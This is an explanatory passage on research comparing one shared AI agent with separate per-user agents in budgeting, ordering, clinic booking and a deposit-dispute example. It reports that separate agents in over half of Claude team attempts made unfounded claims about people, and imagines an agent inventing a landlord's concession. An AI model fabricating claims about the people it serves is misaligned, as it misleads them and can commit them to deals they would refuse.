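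A single agent serving everyone usually achieved more for the group than separate agents serving one user each. When Claude Opus 5 managed the computing budget alone, it got 64% of the best possible value, while separate copies that could message each other got 30%. In the food orders and travel bookings, a single agent fulfilled one user's special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, about twice as often as separate agents did.

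In the clinic, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded with 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for the common agent. But the separate agents reached 95.3% after the researchers gave them clearer rules about booking and about acting on information from other callers. Letting agents talk to each other did not always help, and most models in the clinic did at least as well without direct messages.

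A deposit dispute would be harder for a common agent. Paliskara and colleagues could score most results by their total value to the group, but any settlement between $700 and $1,200 saves the tenant and the landlord the same combined $500 in hearing costs. The total therefore gives the agent no reason to choose one figure over another, and each party would have good reason to want their own adviser. A common agent could instead establish the facts and produce the forecast, while each side kept a separate adviser to help decide what to accept. A weaker party's adviser could also object if the common forecast had missed something in her favour.

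Separate agents would bring their own risks. In the food and travel scenarios, more than half of the Claude teams' attempts included at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for, according to an AI judge. The researchers did not check the judge's ratings against human ones. A landlord's agent that invented a concession could produce a settlement that the landlord would refuse to honour.

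Agents also often acted before reading what the others had told them. The agent that completed an order had nearly always been sent the person's special request, but had read it in time in only about half to two thirds of cases. The researchers reran the Opus 5 failures with a rule that blocked an agent from completing an order while it had unread messages. The request survived in 73% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the rule. A settlement platform could similarly prevent an agent from rejecting an offer until it had read the other side's latest message.
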